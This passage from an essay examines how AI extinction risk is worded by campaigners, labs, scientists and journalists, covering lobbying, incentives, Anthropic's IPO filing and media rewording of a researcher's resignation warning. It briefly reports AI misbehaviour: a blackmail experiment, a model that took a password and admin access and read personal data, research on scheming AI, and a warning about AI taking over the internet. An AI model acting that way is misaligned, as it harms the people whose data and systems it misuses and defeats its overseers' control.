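The true share is probably somewhat lower, since ControlAI had briefed more than 150, and Alfour doesn't say how many others ignored its emails. Lawmakers who agree to a meeting are likely to be more interested than the rest. Still, 35 MPs are enough to refute the claim that politicians can't hear about extinction at all. But Alfour also dismisses quieter work as avoidance, and for that he needs to show that blunt briefings achieve more, which this count doesn't do. Nobody tested what the lawmakers understood, either.

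Alfour also protects his theory from criticism. He expects readers to object that his results apply only to the UK, or that a signature isn't a law. He calls these objections fair, but asks readers why they came to mind first. If every objection is a symptom of the Spectre, no objection can count against his theory.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, responded to the charge of dishonesty by accusing ControlAI of the same thing. He called the group's earlier campaign against deepfakes (fake images, videos or recordings of real people) misleading, because he thought it exaggerated the danger and used cherry-picked statistics. He also guessed that the campaigners cared more about slowing AI down than about deepfakes. Alfour denied that the campaign had been misleading, but in his own essay he counts it among the work ControlAI did before the group escaped the Spectre.

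The argument soon turned to simplification. Alfour quoted the campaign's line "Deepfakes can steal your face, your voice, and your identity" and translated it for the forum's readers as a claim that deepfakes make identity theft and scams much easier than before. The campaign's wording loses little, because few people will think that a video can literally steal a face. Another line said that anyone with internet access could make a deepfake of whoever they wanted. Alfour translated this as a prediction that deepfakes will be everywhere sooner or later, once models that can make them are publicly available. That version adds a condition and turns a statement about the present into a forecast. A critic could have checked whether the original line distorted anything by looking at what tools people could already get when it appeared. Habryka's complaint that the page was all "vibes" is much harder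 to check.

### The case for tact

Some people who work with governments think critics such as Leahy underestimate the downsides of bluntness. Soon after he and Alfour made their accusation, habryka and OliviaJ discussed its fairness in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*. OliviaJ had worked at Conjecture for about half a year and used to hold a view very similar to theirs. After moving to Washington, she became more sympathetic to people who work with government and thought the words "lying" and "cowardice" didn't fit them.

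Another commenter, who had interviewed a number of these people, said they fear that inexperienced campaigners will get a meeting with congressional staff, talk about AI taking over the world and reveal that they don't know how Congress works. The staff would be polite and laugh about it afterwards. When a more experienced group brought a similar proposal six months later, the staff would already associate it with fools. Staff have little time and judge an idea partly by who supports it, so one person's bluntness can damage other people's work.

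The commenter thought the effect was real but worried about its result. If everyone waits for extinction to become a respectable subject before discussing it, it never will, because respectable people have to discuss it first. Each silence may be reasonable, but together the silences can leave a government believing that its advisers aren't very worried. Unlike Leahy and Alfour, the commenter also distinguished between not volunteering a fear, which is normal in politics, and giving a falsely reassuring answer to a direct question, which is a lie.

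Tact can also remove most of a text's content. In 2026 the head of CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, described a joint submission to an international consultation by about ten groups, most of which had signed a public call for limits on dangerous AI. The submission referred repeatedly to "unacceptable risks" without naming any. The drafters feared that officials who disagreed about a particular risk would stop reading. CeSIA spent two weeks considering whether to sign, then sent its own submission, which named the risks. Its head has an interest in the matter, since CeSIA's work includes such advocacy, but he also admits that he removed the page about risks from CeSIA's own website, which he now considers a mistake.

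### How much of the charge concerns plain words

The statements these critics object to were nearly all easy to understand. Franker versions would have been easy to understand too:

| Statement | What critics say it hid | A franker version |
|---|---|---|
| AI might help Iranians make nuclear material | The speaker's main fear is superintelligence | "That worries me, but I'm more afraid that AI will kill everyone" |
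| Scaling policies are a "pragmatic middle ground" | The speaker would prefer a worldwide stop | "I'd rather everyone stopped. I support this because I don't think they will" |
| AI poses "unacceptable risks" | Which risks the groups fear | "We fear that people will lose control of AI" |

These critics are therefore mostly objecting to a lack of candour. If they are right about what the speakers believed, the speakers left out their main fear mainly because it seemed risky to mention, rather than because it was hard to explain.

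The charge does apply to someone who cites complexity as a reason for not saying what they believe. Most listeners can understand "I think this could kill us, and I'm not sure", so complex evidence can't justify leaving that out. The charge also applies to someone who adds so many qualifiers that nobody can tell whether they are worried.

This argument doesn't apply to a researcher who publishes an estimate of 30%, explains it in technical language and objects that newspapers misreport it. She has hidden nothing, and neither Soares's endorsements nor ControlAI's signatures show that a plain version would have informed her readers equally well.

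Candid people can be inaccurate as well. Leahy and Alfour wrote that AI progress should already have stopped, and added, "If we don't, there's more than a 10% chance we all die." A commenter pointed out that this could mean "if we don't stop today" or "if we never stop". Many people who accept the second claim would reject the first. Leahy and Alfour could have made their meaning clear with two or three more words.

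### Caution as a professional habit

Experts may also understate a danger because their training has taught them to distrust drama. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama" in their 2013 paper *Climate change prediction*. They reviewed how well forecasts by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, had held up. In 2001 the IPCC predicted that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. The IPCC's first report had overestimated warming, but the forecasts they reviewed from later reports were either about right or too low.

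Scientists understate risks partly because they fear attack. In February 1992 NASA scientists warned that a major ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and the *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman said the agency would issue no further press release "until we have a complete story to tell". Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse that for many of the IPCC's scenarios, scientists' best guesses were worse than what the report said. If he is right, the scientists failed to be candid in much the way Leahy and Alfour describe.

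But scientists also resist dramatic ideas when nobody is pressuring them. In the 1980s, many geologists and palaeontologists were reluctant to accept that a giant meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs, though no industry or political party cared about the answer. Brysse and colleagues think scientists demand more evidence for frightening conclusions than for others because they value restraint and distrust emotion.

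A careful text can still mislead readers who miss its caveats. In 2007 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. It didn't trust its models of how fast the polar ice sheets might start to flow, so it left out any future speeding-up and said so in the caveats. Soon afterwards, some scientists estimated that the rise could reach two metres. A reader who remembered the range but forgot the caveat would have thought 59 centimetres was close to the worst case. One plain sentence next to the numbers could have prevented this: "The rise could be much larger, because we haven't counted the ice sheets speeding up."

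The evidence for the habit is only suggestive. Brysse and colleagues had few forecasts to check, several of the reviews they relied on used overlapping data, and they present professional norms as one plausible cause among several. When an opinion piece said scientists had badly underestimated climate change, the climate researcher Alexis Berg objected on Science Feedback, a website where scientists review news articles, that their projections had been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s. That is a good reply to the opinion piece, but forecasts can be consistent for decades and still underestimate sea level rise.

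Nobody can check in the same way whether AI researchers understate extinction risk, because there are no outcomes to compare with their forecasts. Many of them state very alarming numbers in public, so not all of them can be understating it. Understatement may be more of a problem in joint reports. Brysse and colleagues suspect that groups which have to agree on a text avoid drama more than their members do individually. In October 2025 Leahy complained that an update to the International AI Safety Report didn't discuss superintelligence or loss of control. Even if he was right, the writers may not have been protecting their jobs or their friends. An editor who suspects this kind of caution can ask the writers which dangers they left out because they couldn't estimate them, and print the answer beside the main finding.

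## Who gains from cautious wording and who gains from blunt wording

An editor or official who suspects a speaker of making an excuse should write down what the speaker stands to gain or lose from each wording. Nearly everyone who speaks about AI risk has something at stake, including the critics who accuse others of making excuses.

| Speaker | Possible gains from cautious wording | Possible gains from blunt wording |
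|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | Calmer customers and regulators | A name for powerful products and for taking safety seriously |
| Company staff | Shares, good relations at work, permission to publish | Influence on public debate |
| Academics | Respect from sceptical colleagues | Attention, students and grants |
| Evaluators | Continued access to companies' models | Support from donors who fear a catastrophe |
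| Campaign groups | Meetings with officials | Members, donations and news coverage |
| Paid video creators | Sponsors who want to look serious | Views |
| Critics of AI risk | Credibility with specialists | Readers who enjoy a firm dismissal |

People who stand to gain from cautious or blunt wording may not let that affect what they write. The evidence that it does affect them is strongest for OpenAI staff, and there is little evidence for almost everyone else.

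### Leaders and staff of AI companies

AI company leaders have reasons to sound alarming and to sound calm, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how they combine the two. Tobacco companies denied that their product was dangerous, but AI leaders warn that theirs could be catastrophic, then present their own company as the responsible one that has to build it first. This description fits what several leaders have said, but it doesn't show that any of them chose their words to make their company look responsible.

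There is documentary evidence that staff can have a financial reason to stay quiet. In 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper saw the agreement that OpenAI gave to departing employees. In a passage that the programmer Willison quotes, she wrote that it banned them for life from criticising the company, and even from admitting that the ban existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned, probably worth millions of dollars. OpenAI soon dropped the terms, apologised and told former staff that it had never cancelled anyone's vested shares and wouldn't do so, according to NBC Los Angeles. Nobody knows how many people had kept quiet because of the agreement. Jacob Coxon spoke out despite forfeiting equity, so the prospect of losing money doesn't silence everyone.

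Companies also decide which research their staff may publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer about an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. Most of their comments concerned appearances rather than accuracy, and some researchers avoided projects they expected the reviewers to block. A former OpenAI researcher said claims about AI's benefits were much easier to get approved than claims about its downsides. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that the economist Tom Cunningham left in 2025, warning colleagues that their team was becoming a "de facto advocacy arm" of the company. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* adds that at least one other employee reportedly quit over the same conflict. Fortune (2024)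 had already reported that Miles Brundage, who led a team preparing for advanced AI, was not the first person at OpenAI to have trouble over research they wanted to publish.

Former employees may have grievances, but these accounts come from different teams and agree with each other. They mostly concern which findings the company publishes, not how plainly it states them. Reviewers who dislike bad news would probably object more to "this model lies to its users" than to a technical sentence with the same meaning, because journalists can quote the first. A researcher could therefore learn to write obscurely to get papers approved. None of the former employees describes doing this, so for now it is only a reasonable guess.

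### Academics and evaluators

University researchers used to have a good reason to avoid talking about extinction. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered the subject "very fringe". Naomi Saphra of Harvard compared their suspicion to how people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. But the subject now attracts students and money. Applications to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, have risen about twentyfold in three years. Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to universities, nonprofits and individuals working on advanced AI. Money and fashion affect which topics academics choose, but Transformer gives no example of an academic changing the wording of a finding for either reason.

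Evaluators such as METR have a reason not to offend AI companies, because they need permission to test the companies' models, but they also depend on donors who fear a catastrophe, which gives them a reason to find danger. METR's founder and several of its researchers used to work at leading AI companies. Transformer's sources said that people generally handle such conflicts of interest in good faith, and its article names no evaluator who softened a sentence to keep access. METR's estimate in November that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before is weak evidence about METR's incentives either way, because it is alarming but could also please a company that wants to be known for fast progress.

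Worried researchers can also exaggerate without meaning to. Transformer quotes a paper that compares research on "scheming" AI with the ape language experiments of 50 years ago, in which scientists read too much into what the animals did. The paper warns that most claims about rogue AI come from a small, close-knit group of researchers who write papers together and may confirm one another's expectations. It treats the danger as serious and calls for better evidence.

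### Campaigners, video creators and their critics

Blunt wording brings campaign groups attention, but it can also make them less respectable. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that the Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman little more than two weeks after hiring him as its director of public engagement. Clips had surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the companies' labs. He said he regretted the language. The center had a reputation to protect, but it also had a moral reason to object, since somebody might have acted on his words.

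People's views on how much the public can understand about AI risk often suit their work. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, doubts that non-experts know enough to contribute usefully to a debate about extinction. He thinks expert credibility is one of the field's strongest assets, and anyone whose influence rests on expertise benefits if others agree. Akshyae Singh says the danger isn't hard to grasp and that he can explain it to his parents. He runs the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for people who make videos about AI safety, which would have little purpose if he were wrong. Both views therefore need to be tested with readers.

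The desire for views led one paid creator to change his wording. When Drew Spartz's video about the blackmail experiment flopped, he put "murder" in the title instead. Sponsors could reduce this pressure by paying creators for how much viewers understand, though understanding would cost more to measure than views.

Critics of AI risk claims also need to keep their audiences. The computer scientist Cal Newport doesn't believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. In a post headlined with the accusation that Anthropic had "just threatened to kill billions of people", he tells readers that the whole business "should make you angry". Newport has no formal ties to Silicon Valley, so he has little to lose by offending it. Strong language also attracts readers to his side of the argument, though there is no evidence that he chose it for that reason.

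The AI industry also pays for political messages. Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by investors and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million. Its donors gain if voters believe strict regulation is unnecessary, and a plain, reassuring slogan can persuade voters of that as well as a technical one can.

### An insular field

Personal ties can affect what people say as much as money does. Transformer reports that a typical safety researcher in the San Francisco area has close friends, colleagues and lovers in the same office or at a leading AI company. Someone who publicly calls a company reckless may therefore be insulting a partner's employer. Critics such as Alfour suspect this kind of pressure, but Transformer reports no case in which it changed a public statement.

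Researchers may also have a more innocent reason for claiming that simplicity and correctness trade off, which is that they mostly talk to each other. In 2023 Krueger listed reasons that safety researchers had given him for not publishing in the usual academic venues, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." People who write only for colleagues get little practice in explaining themselves to strangers. One reader who replied to the article on Transformer blamed the field's poor public communication on this insularity. A researcher from such a circle may sincerely find that she can't state a claim plainly, even though a good editor could do it quickly.

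Others replied that the criticism was out of date, and pointed out that organisations now advertise for recruits on LinkedIn, that most MATS scholars publish at mainstream conferences, and that Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their book for the public. But some prominent insiders have made the same complaint. In a survey of 17 leading AI safety experts in about 2024, the most common criticisms of their own community were that its arguments were too theoretical and that it was too insular. Transformer gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, one of the funders it describes. That makes its criticism somewhat more credible, because the article could have annoyed its main funder.

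### Why a motive doesn't make a claim false

Knowing a speaker's motive tells us how much we can learn from hearing the claim. Suppose an official thinks there is a 40% chance that a certain statement about AI can't be made plainer without becoming less accurate. A researcher then tells her that it can't. If a is the chance that the researcher would say this if it were true, and b is the chance that he would say it if it were false, her new estimate should be:

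P = 0.4a / (0.4a + 0.6b)

The result depends heavily on what he has to gain. These figures are invented:

| Researcher | a | b | The official's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no stake in the answer | 90% | 20% | 75% |
| Gains by saying it | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| Loses by saying it | 30% | 2% | 91% |

The researcher who gains from pleading complexity is making an excuse, since he is equally likely to plead it whether or not it is true. His plea therefore tells the official nothing, and she should still think there is a 40% chance that he is right. Critics who treat an exposed motive as a refutation imply that she should lower her estimate below 40%. That would make sense only if he were more likely to plead complexity when the plea was false, for example because researchers with a sound case usually show the plain versions they tried and explain how they failed.

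In practice, people's motives rarely make them that indifferent to the truth. An official can also seldom estimate a and b well, so it is usually quicker to ask for the plain version and test it.

Researchers are most convincing when they have something to lose by speaking, which is why people pay attention when an AI company's employee says that AI could kill everyone. But the employee deserves this extra credibility only if the warning really does go against their interests, and some critics think such warnings help the industry.

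### Are warnings a form of marketing?

The science writer Philip Ball has made this charge twice since Coxon resigned. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) suggested that alarm might become "a kind of salesmanship", because a technology that could wipe out civilisation must be very powerful. He also quoted the policy expert Jack Stilgoe's warning that such claims may hide present dangers, intentionally or not.

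In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Prospect, October), Ball argued that the industry has been allowed to set the terms of the debate. In his view, technology companies have spread a myth of brilliant men whose creations are beyond most people's understanding. If the public believes this, it has to take the companies' word for both the promise and the danger. The trade-off claim could strengthen the same myth, since it also suggests that only insiders can follow the subject.

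Ball's charge is mainly about who benefits from the September warnings. He doesn't accuse the people who gave them of lying. He thinks Coxon left Anthropic because he was truly worried, and that Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% in good faith. Some of his other objections don't depend on marketing, such as that journalists didn't ask how Hubinger arrived at his number, which is a good question whatever Hubinger's motives were.

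Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, points out that many AI researchers sincerely believe in the danger and have been writing about it since the mid-2000s, before today's chatbots existed. This is strong evidence against the idea that companies invented the fear to sell their products, but weaker evidence about why a company repeats the warning now.

Warnings can also hurt the company that issues them. A government that believes them may restrict the company's products, and after an accident a lawyer could use them to show that the company knew of the danger. But regulation can benefit large companies if smaller rivals can't afford to comply. It's also unclear whether warnings impress investors. In *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Axios, 2026), Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, said he was far less worried about AI ending humanity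 than about security or operational failures that cost money. If most investors agree with him, mentioning extinction does little to help or hurt a company's standing with them.

The marketing theory makes two predictions that anyone can check. People with nothing to sell should be less alarmed than people in the industry, and companies should sound most alarming when trying to attract buyers.

### The mathematicians' letter

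Forty-two mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president, Sir Paul Nurse, on 16 September 2026. In the *Open Letter to Paul Nurse*, they expressed "extreme concern about the pace of development of AI" and its implications for humanity and civilisation. They said that none of them had significant involvement with AI companies.

The mathematician Ben Green announced the letter on fellow mathematician Terence Tao's blog. In *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, Green (2026) wrote that people often ask whether the warnings are just hype from AI companies. He argued that mathematicians can see for themselves how fast AI is developing. Tao supported the letter but couldn't sign it because he had worked with the AI industry.

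The letter counts against the first prediction, since 42 people with no significant stake in AI companies are extremely concerned. It doesn't refute the prediction, because nobody has published how many Fellows declined to sign, and the people who care most about a subject are the most likely to sign a letter about it. Mathematicians also aren't entirely disinterested, since AI is taking over some of their work, which might make them more fearful than other people.

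Mathematicians can tell whether an AI has proved a hard theorem, so they have direct evidence of how quickly AI is improving, but this gives them no special insight into whether a superintelligence would be misaligned. The rule on ties to industry also excludes some of the people who know most about the technology. Tao shared the signatories' opinion, and adding his name to the letter would not have made that opinion any more or less true.

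Vague wording isn't reliable evidence of a financial motive. The mathematicians had no company to protect, but their opening sentence was still vague. "Implications for humanity and civilisation" could mean extinction, mass unemployment or the end of mathematics as a profession. A text may end up vague just because 42 people have to agree on it.

### Anthropic's warning to investors

The second prediction is easier to check, because Anthropic has had to describe the dangers of AI to potential investors. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company must file before it first offers shares to the American public, is dated 26 October.

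US law pushes companies to make such warnings both plain and complete. Since 1998 the Securities and Exchange Commission has required them to write the risk factors in plain English, with short sentences, everyday words and the active voice. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if an S-1 misstates something important or leaves out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They generally don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

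These rules encourage companies to disclose too much. A company loses little by warning of a disaster that never happens, but it may lose in court if it fails to mention one that does. According to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026), Anthropic devoted 93 of 335 pages to risk factors, or 28%. SpaceX devoted 38 of more than 250, or at most 15%.

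The length of the risk section in Anthropic's IPO filing is a poor guide to how worried the company is. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compares Anthropic's 69,800 words of risk factors with Meta's 15,600, but the quantum computing company Quantinuum wrote 50,400 without claiming to endanger humanity. The content of Anthropic's section is more unusual. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Reuters, 2026) notes that few companies, if any, have suggested to investors that their technology could cause human extinction.

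ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the central sentence, which begins "Concerns have been raised" and runs to 61 words. It attributes the concerns to people inside Anthropic and to researchers, regulators and others outside it, who fear that sufficiently advanced AI, without appropriate safeguards, could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The sentence is accurate, but it is long and passive, and investors can't tell from it whether Anthropic shares the concerns. ABC News' plainer subheading has Anthropic saying that its own products could pose an existential risk. This leaves out the condition about safeguards and presents other people's concerns about future AI as the company's opinion of its products.

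Anthropic and its staff have been more specific elsewhere. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, doesn't find the filing's warnings surprising, because the company has long spoken openly about the risks. For example, she cites chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of disaster. In September he also warned that AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents in taking over the entire internet within six to 12 months. The company's technical risk report addresses the narrower question of how dangerous its models are now. According to a news report on Webull, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

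| Where the words appear | The danger | How likely | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-1 filing | "Catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | Could happen without safeguards | No date |
| S-1 filing | AI systems take harmful actions "independently and at scale" | "There is a risk" | No date |
| Technical risk report | Catastrophic harm from misaligned models | "Low" | Now |
| Amodei's public estimate | AI goes catastrophically wrong | 10% to 25% | No date |
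| Amodei's September warning | AI becomes able to take over the internet | Could happen | Within 6 to 12 months |
| Hubinger's post | AI kills everyone | More than 10% | Within a decade |

Most of these statements can be true together, because they cover different dangers and periods. But the numbers come from individuals speaking for themselves, and the filing's warnings include no numbers or dates. Public essays can be vague too. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and may not be mature enough to use it. This conveys a clear sense of danger without saying what might happen.

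The marketing theory predicts the opposite. If talk of extinction sold shares, Anthropic would have had every reason to include its staff's most frightening estimates in the filing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading that the company plays down the danger considerably because it wants to claim a great mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible. Mills calls the same document unusually candid. Both descriptions are fair, since Anthropic told investors more than other companies do but less than its own employees have told the public. The founders' letter to investors presents the company as a way to avoid AI's dangers, which is closer to what Ball has in mind. But The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic also told investors it wasn't clear whether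 its spending on safety would pay off.

The law may explain the odd sentence better than marketing does. A company can easily prove in court that people have raised concerns, but if it gave its own probability, it would have to defend it. Leaving the subject out would also have been risky. Before the filing, The State of AI pointed out that if Anthropic underplayed the danger, Hubinger's public statement would contradict it. The site also predicted that lawyers would describe extinction as a business risk, since securities law assumes that the worst outcome is losing money.

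Anthropic can be concrete when it describes something that has already happened. Mills reports its account of a model that found a password, gained administrator access, changed system settings and read someone's personal information. It could have been equally clear about extinction, using only facts that were already public:

> Some of our own researchers think AI could kill everyone. The head of our alignment science team has put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. This is a personal estimate, and nobody has a reliable way to check it.

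That is shorter than the original, follows the plain-English rule and tells investors more. A lawyer might object that some readers would mistake Hubinger's figure for the company's forecast, but the third sentence makes that unlikely. A journalist who wants the company's own view could ask Anthropic whether its founders share the concerns and how likely they think extinction is. Readers could understand the answers without technical knowledge.

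## Telling a real trade-off from an excuse: the warnings of September 2026

Even if an official knows what a researcher gains by claiming that AI risk is too complex to explain simply, they still have to decide whether to believe the claim. Six questions can help, one about the trade-off claim and five about the speaker.

### Six tests

| Question | What to expect if the trade-off is real and the speaker sincere | What to expect if the plea is an excuse |
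|---|---|---|
| Does a version exist that is both plainer and at least as accurate? | Competent attempts mislead readers | Somebody can usually write one |
| Do the omissions all favour the speaker? | Some help the speaker and some hurt | Nearly all of them help |
| Is the speaker as careful when describing benefits? | Benefits get as many qualifiers as dangers | Benefits get plain, confident words |
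| Does the speaker talk more plainly in private? | Friends outside the field hear the same qualifiers | Friends get a short, clear answer |
| Does the wording change when the incentives do? | The qualifiers survive a change of job | The qualifiers disappear |
| Did the speaker say in advance what readers would misunderstand, and did they? | The speaker names a mistake and readers make it | The speaker predicts only vague confusion, or readers understand |

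To answer the first question, an editor can ask the researcher to share a plain version that failed and point out the sentence that misleads. The editor can then rewrite that sentence and test the new version on readers.

Omissions are worth counting because, if an honest writer's omissions were equally likely to help or hurt her case, five in a row would all help it by chance only once in 32 times. Omissions in a headline are weaker evidence about the writer, because an editor probably wrote it.

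AI's benefits are a good comparison for its risks because forecasts of both are equally uncertain. A company leader who says that AI will cure most diseases within ten years can't consistently refuse to discuss extinction on the grounds that nobody can predict that far ahead.

What researchers say in private is easy to misjudge. They often give each other a "p(doom)", meaning their probability of an AI catastrophe. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. Colleagues know this, so the researcher doesn't need to add a qualifier. It is therefore fairer to compare a researcher's public statements with what they tell a sister or a neighbour than with what they tell colleagues.

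A change of job can also be misleading, since some people resign because they have changed their minds. Their new wording may reflect a new belief, and their old wording may have been sincere.

A prediction about readers is the hardest evidence to fake, because the speaker has to commit to it before anyone responds. The essay *varieties of doom* comes close to making one. Its writer decided not to give a public p(doom) before explaining seven meanings of "doom", which the writer thinks differ morally. The mildest is a feeling that social life is over because machines meet people's emotional needs better than other people do. The writer evidently expects readers to misunderstand which outcome a bare number refers to. Anyone could test this by showing people the number and asking what it is the probability of.

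### Combining the results

Suppose an editor thinks it equally likely that a former company researcher's plea was an excuse or that it was sincere. She then learns that the researcher gained from cautious wording, and that he spoke much more plainly after leaving the company. The chances below are invented:

| Result | Chance if the plea was an excuse | Chance if it was not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
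| The speaker gains from cautious wording | 0.9 | 0.7 | About 1.3 |
| The speaker talks more plainly after leaving | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 |

She multiplies her starting odds by each ratio:

odds = 1 × (0.9 / 0.7) × (0.5 / 0.1) ≈ 6.4

The researcher gained from his wording, but that raises the odds of an excuse only from even to about 1.3 to 1, because sincere people usually gain something from their wording too. He spoke more plainly after he left, which multiplies the odds by five, to about 6.4 to 1, or a probability of 87%. If he had kept his qualifiers after leaving, the multiplier would have been 0.5 / 0.9 instead, and the odds would have dropped to about 0.7 to 1.

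Multiplying the ratios assumes that the results are independent. Among both sincere people and those making excuses, people who gain from caution must be as likely as the rest to speak more plainly after leaving. That is doubtful here, because a sincere employee who gained from caution may have worked for a company whose lawyers cut her plain sentences, which they couldn't do after she left. If sincere people who gained from caution had a 0.2 chance of speaking more plainly after leaving, instead of 0.1, the second ratio would be 2.5 and the final odds only about 3.2 to 1. An editor who has answers to all six questions should be wary of multiplying the ratios for any answers that share an obvious cause.

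Whatever the odds, the editor still has to try a plain version on readers.

### What Coxon and his colleagues wrote

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes the opening post, which accuses both companies of "gambling with our lives".

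The Washington Times (2026) quotes Coxon's central claim, that AI's builders "earnestly believe" it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Coxon added that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but tell him in private that they are afraid. Two days later the opening post had passed 150 million views (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*). By 13 September it had 169 million.

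Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* quotes Hubinger's estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

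Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. He added that more senior employees are generally more worried, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week, gave a more conditional warning. If people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and then "most people could die".

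Coxon and Hubinger agree less exactly than their exchange suggests, because they gave different time limits. Coxon's decade ends in 2029 or 2030, depending on how one counts, and Hubinger's ends in September 2036. If the danger were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would give this chance by the end of 2030, about 4.3 years after the posts:

1 − 0.9^(4.3/10) ≈ 0.044

That is about 4%. Hubinger said "more than" 10% and may not think the danger is spread evenly, so this isn't his estimate for 2030. But it shows that someone can agree with Coxon's "could" and Hubinger's 10% and still think extinction by 2030 is very unlikely.

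Coxon also gave up money. In Axios' *Scoop*, he says he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested. He told Axios he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still has equity in OpenAI, the other company he accused.

### How "could" and "by the end of the decade" changed

In the central sentence, Coxon states who holds the belief, that the event is possible rather than certain, and by when it might happen. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, Davila Montenegro (2026) worried about what happens when people repeat such a warning as a date. He pointed out that predicting dangerous AI by 2030 is a much smaller claim than predicting that, by 2030, companies will also have deployed it and it will have defeated the safeguards and then eliminated humanity.

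Headline writers mostly kept "could" but misstated whose belief it was. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) presents a report about what insiders believe as Coxon's own forecast. TMZ's *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human Race* (2026) goes further, because "reveals" implies that someone knows the date. In the summary, TMZ also promises to tell readers "just how much time we have left".

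Some accounts of the warnings made the deadline later, and one made it earlier. The headline of *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* (Williamson, 2026) puts "within a decade" in quotation marks. The article quotes Coxon correctly, but someone who reads only the headline will think he allowed more than twice as long as he did. *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036* (Leong, 2026) seems to attribute Hubinger's ten years to Coxon, and also calls Coxon a safety researcher, which he wasn't. The summary of paddo's post gives Hubinger's estimate as a more than 10% chance of extinction "this decade", which shortens a ten-year risk to about four years.

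Some versions were too mild. PBS reported that "some" people working on AI believe it could "threaten human life", a phrase broad enough to cover car accidents. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) said researchers acknowledge a "non-zero chance" of extinction in the next decade. One in a billion is also a non-zero chance, so a reader could conclude that the danger is negligible, although Hubinger had put it above one in ten.

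Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) misquoted Coxon as writing "AI can kill us all by the end of the decade", and placed the line beside old predictions of mass starvation. The same editorial gives his real words a few lines later. The misquotation changes "could" to "can" and leaves out the people who hold the belief, which makes him look more like a prophet whose predicted date will pass. Later that month, CBS News' *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?* (2026) replaced "could" with "will", though as a question.

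| Version | Whose view | How possible | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon's post | The people building AI | "Could" | End of the decade |
| Forlini | Coxon | "Could" | 2030 |
| TMZ | Coxon | "Could" | A time he "reveals" |
| Williamson | Coxon | "Could" | Within a decade |
| Leong | Coxon | "Could" | 2036 |
| PBS | Some people working on AI | "Could", of a threat to life | End of the decade |
| Issues & Insights | Coxon | "Can" | End of the decade |
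| CBS News | Nobody named | "Will", as a question | No date |

These are chosen examples, so they can't show how common each change was. But they fit the experiments on caveats, in which journalists kept caution more often when it was part of the main claim than when it was in a separate sentence.

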